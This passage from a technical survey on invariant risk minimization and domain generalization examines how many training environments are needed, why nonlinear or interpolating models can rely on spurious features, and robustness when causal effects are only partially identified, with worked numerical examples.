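with one number $\tilde\mu$ for all of them. The best coefficient on the feature $p\cdot z_e$ is then $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere, although the distribution of the feature may change from one environment to the next. Each environment adds one linear equation, and $p$ has $d_e$ entries to satisfy them with, so a solution exists as long as $E$ is no larger than $d_e$.

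### A direction that two environments cannot rule out

Let $d_e=2$, let all variances be 1, and let the two classes be equally common. The environmental features have mean $(1,0)$ in one training environment and $(0,1)$ in the other. The single invariant feature has mean 0.5.

Each environmental feature is unreliable because it predicts the label in one training environment and is noise in the other. But their scaled sum, the projection onto $p=(0.707,\,0.707)$, has mean 0.707 and a best coefficient of 1.414 in both environments, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. The table gives the accuracy of three rules in training and in a test environment with mean $(-1,-1)$.

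| Features used | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 69% | 69% |
| Direction $p$ only | 76% | 8% |
| Both | 81% | 19% |

IRM selects the rule that uses both, and so does ERM. The two environments are mirror images of each other, so the linear rule with the lowest average loss gives the two environmental features equal weight, which is again the direction $p$. Adding the IRM constraint doesn't change the solution because the ERM rule already satisfies it.

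Adding a third training environment with mean $(1,1)$ removes the problem. The mean along $p$ is 1.414 in that environment, so the best coefficient is 2.83, compared with 1.414 in the other two. No other direction works either. With unit variances everywhere, a direction $b=(b_1,b_2)$ has the same best coefficient in all environments only if $b\cdot\mu_e$ is the same in all of them. That requires $b_1=b_2=b_1+b_2$, so both must be zero, and mixing in the invariant feature does not change this. IRM can therefore use only the invariant feature, which gives 69% accuracy.

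The third environment rules out the direction $p$ only if its mean along $p$ differs from 0.707. A mean of $(0.5,0.5)$, halfway between the first two, would again give 0.707, so $p$ would still pass. The conditions of Theorem 5.1 exclude a mean that lies on the line through two others, and similar arrangements in higher dimensions. They also exclude environments whose variances are all equal, so the theorem does not cover this example, but the calculation above gives the answer directly.

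One might hope that the misleading rule leans on the environmental features only a little. Theorem 5.3 rules this out as a general comfort. With $E\le d_e$ environments and linearly independent means, there is a predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint, uses *only* environmental features, and makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

$$\sigma_e\tilde\mu>\frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert}{\sigma_c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\,\sigma_e\tilde\mu\,\frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert}{\sigma_c}\ \ge\ \Big|\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\Big| .$$

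The first condition requires the environmental direction to separate the classes better than the invariant features do. In the example, this means $0.707>0.5$, which corresponds to the 76% and 69% in the table. The second condition fails only when the classes are very unbalanced or barely separated. In toy examples with various dimensions and variances, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the conditions held until the number of environments was on the order of $d_e-d_c$.

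Adding environments weakens the misleading direction before eliminating it. If the training means have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, $\tilde\mu$ equals $1/\sqrt E$. The purely environmental rule is then more accurate than a rule based on the invariant feature from the example with up to three environments, and equally accurate with four. With ten environments, and $d_e$ at least ten, combining the two kinds of feature still gives 72% accuracy, compared with 69% for the invariant feature alone.

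Rosenfeld and colleagues ran a small experiment whose results closely matched the theorem. The data had three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental ones allowed 99.8% in environments like those in training. At test, the researchers reversed the environmental means. With up to six training environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM, though it occasionally succeeded with exactly six. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor. They suggest that with exactly six environments the misleading solution is a single point, which the optimizer may miss. Training was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless they carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

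"Invariant Risk Minimization", the paper that introduced IRM, gives an earlier guarantee that requires roughly $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation, the number of independent features it retains. This guarantee does not need normal distributions, but it requires more environments. The example above would need 5 instead of 3. An image of 28 by 28 pixels produced by ten underlying features would need more than 850, whereas Theorem 5.1 needs at most ten. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the earlier result does not connect the rank to what IRM minimizes, and does not describe what happens with fewer environments.

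Neither count holds for every kind of data. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, linear IRM kept a rule that used the colour no matter how many training environments it had. When the mixing $f$ is nonlinear, Rosenfeld and colleagues show in Theorem 6.1 that the idea of removing one possibility per environment no longer works.

### Matching features in rounds

Theorem 5.1 is a limit on IRM, and other methods can extract more from the same environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of environments needed from $d_e$ to a number that grows with the logarithm of $d_e$, but under a different model. In the original model, the environmental features have the same variance in all directions, so a single number describes their spread in each environment. In the new model, their covariance matrix is the sum of an arbitrary bounded part and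 a random part, $G_eG_e^\top$, where the entries of $G_e$ are independent normal variables. A covariance matrix has about $d_e^2/2$ distinct entries, compared with $d_e$ for a mean, so each environment provides much more to compare.

Their algorithm divides the training environments into small groups. It then uses one group to find the largest set of perpendicular directions along which the features, given the label, have the same covariance in every environment of the group. The invariant features always pass this test, and taking the largest set ensures that the algorithm keeps them. Some combinations of environmental features may pass too, but with high probability no more than about half of the environmental dimensions remain. The algorithm discards the other directions and repeats the search with a fresh group until the number of dimensions left equals the number of invariant features.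 Then it trains an ordinary classifier on those dimensions.

Halving takes about ten rounds for a thousand environmental features and twenty for a million. Each round needs a constant number of environments, up to further logarithmic factors. Using a new group of environments each round matters because a combination of features that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next, whereas a search over all environments at once can find a combination that happens to match in every one. By a rough count of equations and unknowns, matching all environments jointly would need more than $d/r$ of them, where $r$ is now the number of invariant features.

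The richer covariances alone do not make the older methods work. Chen and colleagues prove that with $E\le d_e$ environments and linearly independent means, some purely environmental direction still has the same best coefficient in every environment, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. They also prove that any linear classifier above a certain training accuracy is wrong at least half the time once the environmental means reverse. ERM can be expected to reach that accuracy when the environmental features are strong.

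In exchange, the method makes strong assumptions. The random part of the covariances must be truly random and independent between environments, the number of invariant features must be known, and the data in each environment must be unlimited. The covariance of the invariant features given the label must also stay the same, which IRM does not require. If one farm has many newborn calves and another has none, the spread of body shapes among cows differs between the farms, and the algorithm may discard body shape even though it identifies a cow equally well on both. Chen and colleagues mention that another simple algorithm needs only a constant number of environments in their model, but they call it extremely brittle. The random covariances evidently account for much of the reduction in the number of environments needed.

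Chen and colleagues tested normally distributed data with 3 invariant and 32 environmental features, using 1,000 samples per environment and between 3 and 15 environments. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy. CORAL, an established method that penalizes differences in feature means and covariances while training the classifier, also needed far fewer environments than ERM or IRM. A second task added a row of 28 noise pixels to MNIST digits. Given the label, the noise had the same mean in all twelve training environments but a different covariance in each, and at test it was unrelated to the label. The full iterative algorithm does not suit neural networks, because its matching stage does not use the label and would not extract useful features. Chen and colleagues instead applied CORAL at several layers of a network, which worked better than matching only at the last layer.

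### How different the environments are

Two environments can be distinct and still be nearly useless as a pair. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this. Their inputs have $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant, and the remaining ones follow $\mu^{(e)}Y$ plus noise, where the vector $\mu^{(e)}$ depends on the environment. They collect the differences between environments in a matrix,

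$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)\big(\mu^{(e)}-\mu^{(e')}\big)^{\!\top}.$$

If $\mathcal F$ has full rank, $d-k$, where $d-k$ is the number of environmental features, then every environmental direction changes between some pair of environments, and apart from coincidences the invariant features are identifiable. The rank is at most $E-1$, so full rank requires at least $d-k+1$ environments, the same count as in Theorem 5.1. If all the $\mu^{(e)}$ are equal, no amount of data identifies the invariant features.

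In the earlier example, the only difference between the means $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is $(1,-1)$, which is perpendicular to $p$, and the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ is 0. Adding a third mean of $(1,1)$ raises the eigenvalue to 1. A third mean of $(0.6,0.6)$ is also formally sufficient, but it lies close to the line through the first two and raises the eigenvalue only to 0.04. In the theory of Zhou and colleagues, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to this eigenvalue, so using $(0.6,0.6)$ instead of $(1,1)$ would require about 25 times as much data.

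They express the main result in terms of a simpler quantity $\gamma$, the largest difference between environments in the average of any one environmental feature. Under regularity conditions, and if the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal F$ is at least proportional to $\gamma^2$, the critical number of samples per environment is

$$n^*\ \propto\ \frac{k\,(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}.$$

Well below $n^*$, every method has a large worst-case error. Well above it, at least one method recovers the invariant features with an error that shrinks as data are added. Halving the diversity $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed. The eigenvalue condition is essential, because the two-environment example has $\gamma=1$ but an eigenvalue of 0.

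Even with enough data and sufficiently diverse environments, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with a single invariant direction and as few as two environments, in which an exhaustive search finds the direction from a moderate number of samples but no fast algorithm can. The result assumes, without proof, that a certain problem of finding a sparse signal is hard, and it concerns specially built worst cases. In synthetic tests with 4 invariant features among 20 and four environments, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. Four environments could suffice for 16 environmental features because the features were not mixed, so a method could examine each one separately. The share of invariant features correctly selected rose from 20% to 100% when $\gamma$ increased from 0.1 to 0.6, and from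 70% to 100% when the sample size increased from 200 to 2,000.

They also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST with different amounts of data, and report these accuracies in the shifted test environment:

| Training images | Greyscale input | Colour suppressed | IRM | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 74.5% | 72.0% | 69.0% |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 91.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |

IRM went from trailing the greyscale network by 10 points to trailing it by 2, but ERM's gap also fell, from 13 points to 3. More data therefore helped ordinary training just as much, and IRM's lead over ERM shrank from 3 points to 1. The task must also be much milder than the original Colored MNIST, where label noise keeps even a perfect digit classifier below the greyscale accuracies in this table.

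A comparison of low and high diversity on the same task is harder to interpret. With high diversity, IRM's accuracy on the worst group of images was 84%, against 76% for ERM. But IRM also led by 61% to 54% with $\gamma=0$, when colour relates to the label in the same way in every environment. The penalty has no variation to detect in that case, so something else must explain the lead.

### When new environments resemble the old ones

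Theorem 5.1 concerns a predictor that must work for any environmental means. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) studies a weaker requirement, that the predictor keep its error below a threshold $\tau$ in nearly all environments drawn from one distribution. It assumes that the training and test environments are independent random draws from that distribution, as when a researcher picks hospitals at random from a national register and later uses the model in others from the same register. Its only other assumption is that some predictor in the chosen class does slightly better than $\tau$ in every environment.

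The number of environments then depends on the *domain shattering dimension*. A set of environments is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, the class contains a predictor with error below $\tau-\alpha$ throughout one group and above $\tau$ throughout the other, where $\alpha$ is a fixed margin. The dimension $D$ is the size of the largest such set. If it is large, a predictor can do well in the training environments and fail in many others. With $n$ training environments and enough data from each, the share of new environments in which the error exceeds $\tau$ is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most of the order

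$$\frac{D\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Dwork and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound that holds after the family of environments is slightly enlarged. They also show that $D$ is at most of the order of $v\log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, $v$ is the number of inputs plus one, so the number of environments again grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. $D$ can be far smaller than this bound, and it is 1 if all environments are sufficiently alike.

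The method minimizes the largest training error instead of the average. ERM, which minimizes the average, can fail even in this setting. Suppose one predictor has an error of 0.3 in every environment, and another has an error of 0 in half of them and 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is only 0.25, although it is no better than guessing in half the environments.

When environments are drawn at random from one distribution, a good rule only needs to work in most of the environments that distribution produces. Suppose that half of all environments have the mean $(1,0)$ from the earlier example and half have $(0,1)$. The rule that uses both the invariant feature and the direction $p$ is then right 81% of the time in every new environment, and discarding $p$ would lower this to 69%. The same rule is right 19% of the time in the environment with mean $(-1,-1)$, but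 that environment never occurs under this distribution, so the bound of Dwork and colleagues doesn't cover it. The bound also allows the rule to fail in environments that are possible but rare.

Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, allows test environments from other distributions and asks how much data each training environment must supply. For a target error $\epsilon$ relative to the best classifier in each environment, the proposed requirement has the form

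$$N\ \ge\ \frac{a}{\epsilon^2E}+\frac{b}{\epsilon},$$

where $N$ is the average number of samples per environment, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the model class and the desired confidence. The requirement falls as environments are added, but never below the fixed floor $b/\epsilon$. With the constants that Zheng uses for illustration and $\epsilon=0.1$, it is about 142 samples for 10 environments, 59 for 100, and 50 in the limit.

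The floor arises because the proof starts with a separate classifier for each environment, trained only on that environment's data. It then assumes that a single classifier trained on all the data does at least as well on the training data as the separate ones, which is not true in general. If two environments give opposite labels to the same inputs, each can have a perfect classifier, but any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however large $N$ is. The formula is therefore unproved for environments that disagree, which are the ones invariant learning is meant for.

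For new environments, Zheng adds a term to the bound for the distance between the training and test distributions, and notes that nothing in training can reduce it. When the distributions do not overlap, this term is more than twice the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) has the same kind of term, and studies a penalty on the model's complexity when data are few. A stronger penalty tightens the bound on how much worse the model can do at test than in training, but it does not reduce the distance, and a model under a very strong penalty may do badly in both training and test.

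## How a nonlinear model can look invariant only on its training data

The number of environments given in the previous section is sufficient only for linear representations. A neural network can apply different rules to different inputs. In Theorem 6.1, Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to construct a predictor that is almost perfectly invariant on the training data but behaves like ERM in new environments far from the training data.

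The data follow the same Gaussian model. Each environment has its own mean $\mu_e$ for the $d_e$ environmental features, whose variances are all 1 for simplicity. The $f$ that mixes the features into an input can now be any function that loses no information, so a flexible enough representation can still recover $z_c$ and $z_e$. The theorem also covers a linear $f$, because only the representation has to be nonlinear.

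### One predictor with two rules

Examples with label $+1$ have environmental features scattered around $\mu_e$, and examples with label $-1$ around $-\mu_e$. A typical example lies about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its centre. Draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, with $\epsilon>1$, around $\mu_e$ and another around $-\mu_e$ for every training environment, and let $\mathcal B$ be the region that the balls cover together. The representation is

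$$\Phi_\epsilon(x)=\begin{cases}(z_c,\,0) & \text{if } z_e\in\mathcal B,\\ (z_c,\,z_e) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The classifier on top weights $z_c$ by $\beta_c$, the coefficients of the optimal invariant predictor, and $z_e$ by $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$, the coefficients that minimize the average training loss. Inside the balls the environmental features are zero, so the predictor equals the optimal invariant one. Outside the balls it equals the ERM solution.

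The share of training data outside the balls is at most

$$p_\epsilon=\exp\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\}.$$

With $d_e=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, the balls have a radius of 14.1, and the typical example lies 10 from the centre of its ball. The probability that an example falls outside the balls is at most $p_\epsilon=e^{-12.5}$, or about 4 in a million. The exact probability is about 1 in 85 million, so a training set of a million images would probably contain no example outside the balls. The construction needs many environmental features to work this well. With $d_e=10$, the bound rises to 29%.

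### Why the penalties barely register it

The coefficients on the invariant features are optimal, so they add nothing to the gradient that IRMv1 penalizes. For the environmental coefficients, each example contributes its prediction error times the environmental features that the classifier receives. Those features are zero for examples inside the balls, so only the share $p_\epsilon$ of examples outside can contribute to the gradient. IRMv1 squares the gradient, so the penalty is proportional to $p_\epsilon^2$.

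If the training means have length 10, the bound in the proof limits the penalty to about $3.4\times10^{-8}$. Even with the penalty weight of about 91,257 from the original Colored MNIST experiment, this adds at most about 0.003 to the objective. V-REx does no better, because the predictor's error rates can differ between training environments by at most $p_\epsilon$, which limits their variance to $p_\epsilon^2/4$, or about $3.5\times10^{-12}$.

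The objective may even be lower for this predictor than for the truly invariant one. The predictor uses more information on the few examples outside the balls, which usually lowers the loss there and reduces the average loss by an amount proportional to $p_\epsilon$. Since the penalty shrinks with $p_\epsilon^2$, this reduction exceeds the weighted penalty for any fixed penalty weight once $d_e$ is high enough. This argument assumes unlimited data. If a finite data set has no examples outside the balls, there is no reduction or penalty, and the objective has the same value for both predictors.

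Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee for small penalties does not apply here because it covers only linear and polynomial models, which cannot change their rule at the edge of a ball. If the model can be any function, a small penalty on the training data does not limit what the model does elsewhere.

### How far away the test environment must be

With $E$ training environments, the theorem requires the test mean to be at least $(\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from every $\mu_e$ and every $-\mu_e$, for some $\delta>0$. All but a share

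$$q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

of the test examples then fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the ERM solution. With $d_e=100$ and $\epsilon=2$, a remaining share of $q=0.001$ requires a distance of 42.9 for 10 training environments, 49.7 for 1,000 and 58.1 for a million. In the linear theorem, 101 suitable environments would have settled the matter. Here a million environments only push the required distance out by about a third.

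These distances are larger than necessary, because the proof allows the test examples to spread by $\sqrt{d_e}$ in the direction of each ball when they spread by only 1. If the test mean is a distance $m$ from a training mean, the squared distance of a test example from that training mean averages $m^2+100$, and the edge of the ball is at a squared distance of 200. At $m=20$, practically no test example lands in a ball, even with a million training environments. With 10 training environments, a distance of 14.1 keeps at least 99.5% of the examples outside. That is also the typical distance between two means whose 100 entries are independent with variance 1. Almost all examples from a new environment can therefore fall outside the balls even if it is drawn in the same way as the training environments.

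The balls come in pairs, so a test environment that mirrors a training environment, with mean $-\mu_e$, lies inside one of them. The predictor does not use the environmental features there and does as well as in training. The shift in Colored MNIST was only a reversal of this kind, but here the new mean must be both reversed and distant to cause a failure.

### What happens when the correlations reverse

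Outside the balls, the error is that of ERM. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that the ERM coefficients are reasonably predictive in every training environment, in the sense that $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}\cdot\mu_e\ge(1-\gamma)\,2\lVert\mu_e\rVert^2$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. They take a test mean that reverses a combination of the training means, $-\sum_e\alpha_e\mu_e$, and require

$$\sum_e\alpha_e\lVert\mu_e\rVert^2\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2/\sigma_c^2+|\beta_0|/2+\sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}}{1-\gamma},$$

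where $\beta_0$ is the classifier's constant term and $\sigma_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is the standard deviation of its score given the label. The condition makes the reversed environmental features strong enough to cancel the contribution of the invariant features and then push the average score two standard deviations past zero on the wrong side. A normal variable is on the wrong side of zero 97.7% of the time in that case. The theorem rounds this down and subtracts the examples that may still fall inside the balls, so the error is above $0.975-q$, or 97.4% with the values above.

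For example, suppose the classes are equally common and the invariant features alone give 84% accuracy. Suppose also that the training means all have a component of about 2 along one direction, while their other components differ and average out. ERM then has a coefficient of about 4 along that direction. For an example with label $+1$, the invariant features add 2 to the score on average, and the score has a standard deviation of 4.47. If the test mean has a component of $-2.74$ along the shared direction, the average score is about $-9$ and the predictor is wrong 97.7% of the time. If the component is $-2$, it is wrong 91% of the time. It was wrong 16% of the time in training, where it used only the invariant features.

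Using environmental features can raise or lower test error, depending on the environment. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyzes ERM with two binary features, one invariant and one environmental. With a standard penalty on large weights, ERM follows the environmental feature whenever its average correlation with the label in training exceeds that of the invariant feature. In one example, the environmental feature's correlation is 0.80 and the invariant feature's is 0.55, so ERM follows the environmental feature. Its error is 65% in a test environment where the environmental feature's correlation is $-0.30$, but 15% where it is 0.70. The invariant rule has an error of 22.5% in both. Li's model has no invariance penalty, so it describes only the rule that the predictor of Theorem 6.1 falls back on.

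### The coverage argument

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM is safe only if the training environments roughly cover the possible environments. In that case, they consider IRM unnecessary, because ERM or a method that minimizes the largest risk across the training environments should perform just as well.

Covering a space of 100 features is impractical if the environments vary freely. When the means have length 20, the examples lie about 22.4 from the origin. Comparing volumes shows that filling a ball of that radius takes at least $8\times10^{19}$ balls of radius 14.1, and each environment provides only two. Coverage is realistic only if the environments vary in a few directions.

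The second half of the conclusion does not hold in general, because ERM is a safe substitute for IRM only if the training environments cover the possible correlations between features and label as well as the inputs. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, every training environment contains all four combinations of digit and colour. The inputs are therefore covered, and there is no region outside the training data where a predictor could switch to another rule. ERM still fails when the colour correlation reverses, while exact IRM does not. In the Gaussian model with widely separated means, the two kinds of coverage occur together, because an example's environmental features reveal roughly which environment it came from.

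Kamath and colleagues make the related objection that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize the training environments. The theorem is thus strongest where each environment occupies its own region of the input space, as photographs from cameras at different sites might. It implies little about environments that contain the same inputs in different proportions.

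### Whether training finds such a solution

Theorem 6.1 proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training finds it. A network trained by gradient descent is unlikely to learn a rule that changes abruptly at the surface of a ball where it has no data. But nothing in the objective leads it to the invariant rule in that region either. What the network does there depends on its architecture and training procedure, which the theorem does not address.

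*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) studies linear classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. The inputs have one invariant direction $\mu_c$ and one environmental direction $\mu_s$. In an environment with parameter $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, inputs with label $y$ are normally distributed with mean $y\mu_c+y\theta\mu_s$. There are two training environments, one with $\theta=1$. Two environments are normally enough to eliminate a single environmental feature when data are unlimited, but here the data are limited and the inputs have many more dimensions than there are training examples.

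A classifier *interpolates* if it labels every training example correctly. The theorem also requires every example to lie at least a small margin from the decision boundary. For suitable strengths of the two directions, any learning rule that produces such a classifier has a worst-case error of at least 50%, with probability at least 99%. This holds even if the rule knows which environment each example came from. In the same setting, an algorithm that does not interpolate achieves a worst-case error as low as desired.

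The cause is the noise in the examples. With so many dimensions, a learner gets information about the two directions only from its data, so the useful part of its weight vector $w$ is a weighted sum of training examples. Each example is mostly its own noise, so the classifier can get it right with a margin only by giving that example enough weight. Every example from the first environment also contains the environmental direction at full strength, so fitting them all increases the classifier's reliance on $\mu_s$. If $w\cdot\mu_s$ is at least as large as $w\cdot\mu_c$, the average score at $\theta=-1$ is zero or has the wrong sign, and the error is at least 50%.

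The invariant classifier $w=\mu_c$ also separates the training data in this setting, but no algorithm can reliably distinguish it from the other classifiers that do. As in Theorem 6.1, good and bad predictors look alike on the training data. Wald and colleagues go further and show that every interpolating method learns a bad predictor.

Unless one environment is far larger than the other, the theorem requires that the environmental direction be stronger than the invariant one and that the second environment not show a clear reversal. With environments of 800 and 100 examples and the largest margin the theorem covers, $\theta$ in the second environment must be above about $-0.04$. The proof covers only linear classifiers. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear ones but leave that to later work.

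An invariance penalty does not by itself prevent interpolation. Once a model labels every training example correctly and with high confidence, its loss is close to zero in every training environment. The gradient that IRMv1 penalizes and the variance that V-REx penalizes are then close to zero too. Wald and colleagues prove that, for linear models trained on separable data with losses such as the logistic loss, the IRMv1 penalty favours large margins, the condition under which the theorem applies.

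Their simulations used 800 examples with $\theta=1$ and 100 with $\theta=0$, and increased the number of dimensions. In low dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods had clearly higher worst-case accuracy than ERM. As the number of dimensions grew, all five methods reached perfect training accuracy and their advantage over ERM faded, with IRMv1 becoming practically indistinguishable from ERM. The successful IRM network on Colored MNIST fits this pattern because it was far from interpolating that task's noisy labels.

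The successful algorithm has two stages, which use separate halves of the data. The first stage fits a classifier to each environment, giving $w_1$ and $w_2$. The second learns only how to combine them, under the constraint that positive examples receive the same average score in both environments. If the environments have $\theta=1$ and $\theta=0.5$, the combination $w_2-0.5\,w_1$ cancels the environmental direction and keeps half of the invariant one. Even if the first stage interpolates its training data, the second learns only two weights, so it cannot fit the noise.

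A test on photographs gave a similar result. The Waterbirds data set shows water birds and land birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds, which usually match the bird. Wald and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from a fixed network, with a penalty for missing more birds of the target class on one background than on the other. The penalty reduced this gap when the classifier had few features, but stopped working at about 1,000, where the classifier began to interpolate. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap by 20% on average, whatever the number of features. The result supports the explanation, but the experiment tested a fairness penalty on two known backgrounds and did not measure accuracy in an unseen environment.

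### What remains of a feature under a penalty

Even without interpolation, training may stop short of the invariant rule. Wang and colleagues analyse a small model in which the reliance on a feature, $\beta$, is the product of two trained parameters. To leading order, and for V-REx when the environments are equally hard for a model that ignores the feature, the penalties of IRMv1 and V-REx grow with $\beta^2$. They are therefore very weak when $\beta$ is small. In the simplest version of the model, the reliance that remains after training is

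$$|\beta|=\frac{|a|-\mu}{m+\lambda\gamma},$$

where $a$ is the average product of feature and label, $\mu<|a|$ the strength of weight decay (a standard penalty on large parameters), $m$ the average squared size of the feature, $\gamma$ its sensitivity to the environment and $\lambda$ the penalty weight. With $a=0.5$, $\mu=0.2$, $m=2.25$ and $\gamma=1$, the reliance is 0.133 without a penalty, 0.024 at $\lambda=10$ and 0.003 at $\lambda=100$. It never reaches zero. Small networks showed the same gradual decline, although IRMv1 can drop abruptly at high weights. This leftover reliance affects all inputs, unlike the reliance in Theorem 6.1, which appears only outside the training regions.

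In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with 25% label noise and a bright marker in one corner. The marker predicted the label in all four training environments, but this relation was reversed in the test data. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Digit images in the four environments | ERM | V-REx |
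|---|---|---|
| The same images in each | 0.215 | 0.735 |
| Different images, matched by digit | 0.217 | 0.545 |

When the environments differed only in the marker, V-REx with a penalty weight of 30,000 nearly eliminated the marker's influence and came close to the best result that the digits allow. Training a nonlinear network can therefore produce a nearly invariant rule. With different images in each environment and a weight of 1,000, V-REx was only slightly better than guessing, and single runs ranged from 0.505 to 0.637. Each environment also had only a quarter as many training images, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of different images from that of less data. In both cases, the training data included images with and without the marker, so the test did not take the network into the kind of region outside the training data that Theorem 6.1 describes.

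The order in which training uses the data can also matter. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, 2024) studies the recovery of a matrix from indirect measurements, where each environment adds its own strongly varying component to a shared one. Stochastic gradient descent that keeps the environments separate learns the shared component without any invariance penalty, while the same method on pooled data also learns the varying components. The proof is specific to this problem and relies on large differences between the environments.

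*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) addresses overfitting when there are few environments by extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty beyond the training distributions, to imitate a more diverse set of environments. This can increase the penalty for relying on a varying feature, but the penalty still depends only on the training examples, so a rule that applies only to inputs unlike any of them goes unpenalized.

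## Shifts that training never showed and inputs outside its range

A better penalty or optimizer cannot help when the training data lack information needed for a new environment. This happens when the new environment changes something that stayed the same throughout training, as on the farm without ear tags, or when the invariant feature takes values that never occurred in training, as with the newborn calves. In both cases, guaranteeing good performance there requires an assumption from outside the data.

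### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose that $Y$ is a quantity to predict from two inputs. The training environments shift $X_1$ by different amounts and leave $X_2$ alone, and in all of them

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. Two causal explanations fit these data equally well. Either $X_2$ is a cause of $Y$, or a hidden variable affects both and $X_2$ itself has no effect. Now let a new environment raise $X_2$ by 3. Under the first explanation $Y$ rises by 3, and under the second it stays where it was.

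ERM, IRM and V-REx all learn the rule $X_1+X_2$, because it is the best rule in every training environment and has a risk of 1 in each. No amount of training data can show whether $X_2$ is a cause. If it is, then in the new environment $X_1+X_2$ still has a risk of 1, while the rule $X_1$ has a risk of 11. If it is not, the risks are 10 for $X_1+X_2$ and 2 for $X_1$.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem in a general linear model,

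$$X_e = A_e + \eta,\qquad Y_e = \beta^{*\top}X_e + \xi .$$

The shift $A_e$ differs between environments, while the causal coefficients $\beta^*$ and the joint distribution of the noise terms $\eta$ and $\xi$ stay the same. The noise terms may be correlated, which allows for hidden common causes. No environment can shift $Y$ or the hidden causes directly, and one training environment has no shift.

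The training data determine $\beta^*$ only in the directions in which $A_e$ varied. In any other direction, a larger causal effect combined with a weaker noise correlation gives the same data, as in the example. The worst-case risk of a predictor depends on $\beta^*$, so it is only *partially identified*, meaning that the data are consistent with more than one value for it. Kostin and colleagues look for the predictor that minimizes the largest of these possible values. They have to assume a limit $C$ on the length of $\beta^*$, because otherwise the largest value can be infinite.

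Let $\gamma$ be the strength of the test shifts in directions seen in training, and $\gamma'$ their strength in new directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. The largest possible worst-case risk of a predictor with weights $\beta$ is then

$$\gamma'\big(C_{\ker}+\lVert R^\top\beta\rVert\big)^2+\gamma\,(\beta^{S}-\beta)^\top M_{\text{seen}}(\beta^{S}-\beta)+R_0(\beta).$$

Here $\beta^S$ is the part of $\beta^*$ that the training data determine, and $C_{\ker}=\sqrt{C^2-\lVert\beta^S\rVert^2}$ is the greatest length the rest can have. $M_{\text{seen}}$ describes the shape of the shifts in the old directions, and $R_0$ is the risk without shift. The first term adds the two lengths because the true effect may have the opposite sign to the predictor's weight.

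In the example, let $C_{\ker}=2$, so that the true effect of $X_2$ can be anywhere from $-2$ to $2$. For a predictor with the right weight on $X_1$ and weight $b$ on $X_2$, the formula becomes $\gamma'(2+|b|)^2+(1-b)^2+1$. Here $\gamma'$ is the upper limit on the mean squared shift of $X_2$.

| $\gamma'$ | ERM ($b=1$) | Ignoring $X_2$ ($b=0$) | Best choice of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 ($b=1$) |
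| 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.80 ($b=0.4$) |
| 1 | 10.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 ($b=0$) |
| 4 | 37.00 | 18.00 | 18.00 ($b=0$) |

The best predictor relies less on $X_2$ as the possible shift grows and ignores it once $\gamma'$ reaches 0.5. Kostin and colleagues prove more generally that, for large enough shifts in new directions, the best achievable predictor gives those directions no weight, which they describe as abstaining. Its worst-case risk, which no algorithm can improve on, still grows with $\gamma'$, here by 4 per unit, because $Y$ may respond to the shift in a way that the data do not reveal.

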